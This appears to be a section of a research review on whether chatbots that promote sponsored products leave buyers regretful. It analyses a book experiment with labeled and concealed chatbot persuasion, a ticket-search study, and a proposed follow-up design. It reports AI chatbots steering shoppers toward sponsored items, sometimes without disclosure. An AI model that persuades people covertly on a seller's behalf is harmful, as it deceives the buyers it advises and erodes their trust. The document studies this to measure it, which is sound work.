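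Ratings can capture disappointment with products people keep, but only from buyers who choose to leave one. About a third of buyers in the chatbot experiment rated an order, compared with 13% to 16% in the other three experiments on the platform. The chatbot may have influenced which buyers left ratings. Suppose 85% of buyers are satisfied in both groups and 30% of all buyers normally leave a rating. If a pleasant chat raises that share to 42% among satisfied buyers and has no effect on the rest, 88.8% of ratings in the chatbot group will be positive instead of 85%. This relative rise of about 4.5% matches the measured one, even though buyers are no more satisfied. However, the change in who leaves ratings would have to be fairly large to produce the whole effect. Reporting the share of buyers who rated an order in each group would help readers judge how likely this is.

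Ratings also depend on what customers are asked to rate. When the platform gave its human agents live translation from a language model, customer satisfaction rose by 5.2%, according to the platform's own analysts, who did not report whether the increase was statistically significant. Customers answered the survey immediately after the chat, so it measured whether they liked the service they had just received. Product ratings come later, but they can reflect slow delivery or a damaged box as well as poor advice.

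Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking a random sample of buyers whether they would make the same purchase again, particularly if most of them answered. The sample would include people who kept a cheap product or bought a service. Salvi and colleagues asked participants in the sponsored-book experiment how satisfied they were with their choice, but only right after the shopping task, before anyone could have read the book.

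## Regret and satisfaction when buyers look back

Regret is the wish to have chosen differently, whether that means another product, a cheaper one or none at all. It is distinct from satisfaction with the product and from satisfaction with the conversation in which the buyer got advice. A shopper may enjoy a friendly chat, like the coat she bought and still regret the purchase when she sees the same coat for less in another shop. In the clothing experiment described in ProMarket, chatbot users spent more without getting better products, but someone who is happy with a 13-euro shirt has little reason to look for an 11-euro one and so may never regret the purchase.

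A single question about satisfaction cannot separate buyers' judgments of the product from their judgments of the chatbot. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a study of shopping assistants, used separate questions about the final product, the conversation and the worry that the assistant might manipulate people with sponsored recommendations. The sponsored-book experiment also collected several measures, and they did not all change in the same way.

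### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Only the second choice counted.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Change in points (95% interval) | Switched to cash | Switched to the book |
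|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 (−3.1 to 0.6) | 10 | 5 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 (−5.1 to −1.4) | 14 | 1 |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 (−7.9 to −2.5) | 26 | 5 |
| Labeled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 (−7.5 to −2.5) | 23 | 3 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 (−7.7 to −2.7) | 24 | 3 |

No two groups differed significantly in the first choice. The researchers argue that people would readily have traded their books for cash if a chatbot had only pressured them, and conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced them.

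Nearly two thirds of participants, including most people in every group, preferred one dollar to the book they had chosen from a catalog with an average price of $7.40. Some may still have wanted to read the book but planned to borrow it from a library, or disliked waiting up to a month for it. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that persuasion left people firmly attached to their choices.

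The offer also tests whether participants prefer their book to a dollar, but the main question about steering is whether they would prefer one of the other books. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at $2 and another book on the list at $4. If the chatbot talks her into the sponsored one, she loses $2 in value but still keeps the book, because she prefers it to the dollar. Letting participants swap their book for one of the other four would have revealed this kind of loss.

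The data put some limit on how much less the persuaded readers could have valued their books. The share who kept their book was 4.6 percentage points higher with active persuasion than with search placement, with a corrected interval from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher. This average includes people the chatbot didn't steer, so it would understate any harm to those it did. Active persuasion moved about 39 of every 100 participants to a sponsored book, so if it affected only them, an overall fall of 4.7 points would mean a fall of about 12 points among them. Modest harm therefore remains possible, although the estimated effect is positive.

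Persuasion may even have led more people to keep their book. The share who kept it was about 8 percentage points higher, on average, across the three persuasion groups than with chat placement (rough interval 3 to 13). This comparison was not preregistered, and the models wrote descriptions only for the persuasion groups, so fuller descriptions could explain the difference. The higher share also would not show that the books suited people better, because participants decided within minutes of reading the sales pitch. A pitch that inflates expectations can lead people to keep a book that disappoints them when they read it.

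People also tend to defend choices they have made, partly because giving one up means admitting a mistake. Everyone in the experiment had chosen a book, so this tendency could have raised the share who kept it in all five groups and hidden differences in how well the books suited them. It may also explain why most of those who kept their book stood by that decision after learning about the sponsorship. To test whether people keep a book because they are convinced by the pitch or because they want to justify their choice, researchers could show people the same pitch and then give them the sponsored book without letting them choose. If they kept it as often as people who had chosen it, the pitch itself would have made the book attractive.

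### Ratings of the chat and of the book

Participants also answered a survey after the shopping task. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Group | Experience with the tool | Satisfaction scale | Confidence that the book is a good fit | Likelihood of reading it within a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search placement | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| Chat placement | 4.16 | 4.19 | 3.84 | 4.36 |
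| Active persuasion | 4.16 | 4.16 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| Labeled persuasion | 4.03 | 4.11 | 3.78 | 4.34 |
| Concealed persuasion | 4.08 | 4.11 | 3.76 | 4.24 |

All four chat groups rated the experience 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the search group did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Confidence was slightly lower in the persuasion groups, though chance could easily explain the difference. The interval for active persuasion compared with search runs from 0.19 points lower to 0.07 points higher, so a large loss of confidence is unlikely.

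The satisfaction scale is harder to interpret because it combines ratings of the tool and the book. Its questions cover ease of use, relevant recommendations, control and enjoyment, and only one is about the chosen book. The paper's main text reports significantly higher satisfaction in the chat groups than in the search group, but the supplement shows this only for chat placement and active persuasion.

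In every group, people said on average that they were between "likely" and "very likely" to read the book, yet most people took the dollar. Ratings given right after a choice therefore seem to be a poor guide to how much people want the product.

UBC News' *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018) describes research from before today's chatbots. Personalization made shoppers more confident in their purchases, but shoppers without it chose better products more often because they searched more thoroughly.

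### Why some readers gave up their books

After learning which books were sponsored, about one in six people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book switched to the dollar, compared with about one in 13 in the search group. The net fall was 4 points larger with active persuasion than with search placement (rough interval 0.6 to 7.4), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

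It is less clear that the sales pitch caused the fall. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points even in the chat placement group, which got no sales pitch. The average fall in the persuasion groups was only about 2 points larger, a difference that could be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the change to psychological reactance, resistance to pressure on one's freedom to choose, but they did not ask participants why they switched. Regret about the product should appear mainly among people who had chosen a sponsored book, while anger at the method could lead anyone to give up their book, even if they had ignored the promotion. The researchers report the change only for each group as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether people with sponsored books were more likely to switch.

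Some participants may have corrected a belief without feeling regret. A reader who learns that a chatbot praised a thriller because it was sponsored has less reason to expect the book to be good, and may calmly decide that they would rather have a dollar. The labeled group's results make this explanation less convincing, because those participants had already been warned and had seen the labels, yet the share who kept their book fell by about as much as in the other persuasion groups.

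The researchers suggest that participants learned more from the explanation than from the labels, because it presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation. It may also have implied that a sensible person would now give up the book. Anger explains the labeled result reasonably well, but taking the dollar was an odd way to express it, because the same researchers offered both the book and the money.

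### Choosing tickets for real events

Chat does not always make shopping more pleasant. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose an event from about 4,000 Ticketmaster listings in New York City. They randomly assigned each person to use ordinary menus with a search box, a chatbot, or both.

Participants then chose between the ticket and cash amounts from $0 to $50, in steps of $5. One in 20 received a prize based on their choice at one randomly selected amount. Participants therefore had nothing to gain by exaggerating, and their choices show roughly how much each person valued the ticket, which can't be learned from a single $1 offer.

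| Interface | Participants | Average value of the chosen ticket | Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | Minutes spent searching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Menus and search box | 104 | $27.93 | 5.88 | 2.75 |
| Chat only | 156 | $24.97 | 5.32 | 3.57 |
| Both | 102 | $30.44 | 6.04 | 2.91 |

People who had only the chat were less satisfied with both the event and the search than people who had only menus or both tools. They also valued their tickets less than people who had both tools (p = 0.024), but the $3 difference between them and people who had only menus could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that chat would produce better choices than menus.

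The losses were mostly among people who had no particular artist, team or venue in mind. Chat users had no menus showing what was available, so they often asked for kinds of events that the catalog lacked. They also tended to pick from the top of the list, perhaps because typing requests had already taken effort. The results did not differ significantly between an older model and two newer ones, but with only about 50 people per model, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real difference.

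The results of Allu and Kagan's ticket experiment differ from those of the book experiment partly because the chatbots were compared with different ways of shopping. The book shop's search page had no filter menus, while the ticket site let people filter by date and type of event. People who could use both chat and menus did about as well as people with menus alone. Similarly, shoppers in Kaiser and colleagues' appliance experiment were as satisfied with an assistant alongside the ordinary shop as without one. The ticket chatbot promoted nothing, so low satisfaction doesn't prove that a chatbot steered buyers. Like the book experiment, the ticket experiment ended too early to measure later regret.

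### Why later regret is hard to trace

Chat records rarely show how a purchase turned out. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* examined 67 conversations in which people sought advice about buying something. Only 18 contained a later message about the same purchase, and in the 47 follow-up messages, no one reported buying the product or deciding against buying that kind of product. People may have been satisfied, disappointed or still undecided when they stopped writing.

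Shops record purchases but usually have no record of the advice buyers got from an outside assistant. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their later visits to 20 large online retailers. After an assistant had recommended a product, 89% of store visits showed no sign of the assistant, and 54% followed a web search. A retailer that surveyed only customers who clicked a chatbot's link would therefore miss most people who had received advice. The researchers work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of traffic, but their result agrees with Kaiser and Schulze's warning that last-click records understate ChatGPT's contribution.

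When someone expresses regret in a chat, researchers must decide whether the chatbot contributed to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, counts regret only if the user connects it to the AI's influence, so a remark such as "I'm so stupid" is not enough on its own. This rule excludes ordinary regret but also misses buyers who blame themselves for a choice that a chatbot shaped. Such buyers may be common, since more than three quarters of the readers in the active persuasion group reported no bias.

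### Blaming the seller, the machine or oneself

Much of the evidence on blame comes from imagined situations, which makes it weaker. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault between AI systems and people. The paper draws on a theory in which blame depends on who caused the harm and whether they intended it. If the harm was unintentional, blame also depends on whether they had a duty to prevent it and could have done so.

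The paper reviews earlier experiments with mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made mistakes, but in another they blamed automated drivers more. When stories described a moral violation by an AI system, participants judged the AI more harshly but not the organization, programmers or users behind it.

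If the theory applies to shopping, a buyer who learns that a company told its chatbot to push a product should blame the company, because the company intended the influence and could have prevented it. A buyer who doesn't know about the instruction may blame the chatbot for bad advice or herself for following it. None of these experiments tested that prediction with a purchase.

People may also judge a poor offer less harshly when it comes from a machine. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2021), as summarized in the online textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, found that consumers were more satisfied and more likely to buy when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI rather than a person, but responded better to a person when the offer was better than expected. Their explanation was that people attribute weaker intentions to AI. A chatbot could therefore protect a seller from some anger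 over a bad deal, but reactions to an offer may not predict how people feel after owning the product for a month.

In a survey reported by Chain Store Age, 75% of respondents said they would trust AI agents less if brands paid to influence the recommendations, and the same share said they would trust those brands less. The respondents were predicting how they would react to a hypothetical situation, and a much smaller share of readers gave up their books after learning about real sponsorship. Both results can be right, because someone can lose trust in an assistant and still want the book it recommended. The lost trust would show up more clearly in where that person shops next.

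Another study, *Would I regret being different?* (2025), measured regret with the five-question Decision Regret Scale. Participants imagined being an employee in a story about using AI at work and reported the regret they felt in that role. The scale would be useful for studying real purchases, but answers about an imagined job provide little evidence about how often chatbot customers regret what they bought.

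### A study that would follow buyers for three months

To measure regret properly, researchers could recruit people who have already decided to buy headphones with their own money. Everyone would buy a pair, so the chatbot could not change who was in the follow-up. The researchers would randomly assign people to an ordinary shop, a neutral chatbot, or a chatbot that promotes a randomly chosen pair. Some of the promoted headphones should be slightly worse or more expensive than the alternatives, since buyers steered between equally good products would have little to regret.

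On the day of purchase, after two weeks and after three months, buyers would answer separate questions about the headphones, the conversation and their regret. At two weeks, the researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of each group which headphones were sponsored and whether the chatbot had promoted them. Everyone could then exchange their pair for any other they had seen, free of charge. Exchanges among buyers who were not told would measure disappointment with the headphones, and additional exchanges among those who were told would show how much learning about the promotion changed their minds.

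Finally, each buyer would choose between a $10 voucher for the same shop and a $9 voucher for a competitor. Someone who likes the headphones but is angry about the promotion could keep them and take the competitor's voucher, while someone who dislikes the headphones but still trusts the shop could exchange them and take the shop's voucher. Researchers could also ask an open question about who was responsible for a poor choice, to learn whether buyers blamed the company, the chatbot or themselves, and code the answers both with and without the requirement that buyers mention the AI's influence.

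The study would need to be larger than the book experiment. Suppose 20% of the neutral chatbot's customers would exchange their headphones. If the promoting chatbot steers a third of its customers and raises the exchange rate among them by 15 percentage points, its overall rate would be only 5 points higher, at 25%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 1,100 respondents per group who had not learned about the promotion, and another 1,100 per group who had. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit almost 3,000 people per group. They would also have to report each group's response rate, because unhappy buyers may be more likely to ignore an email from the shop.
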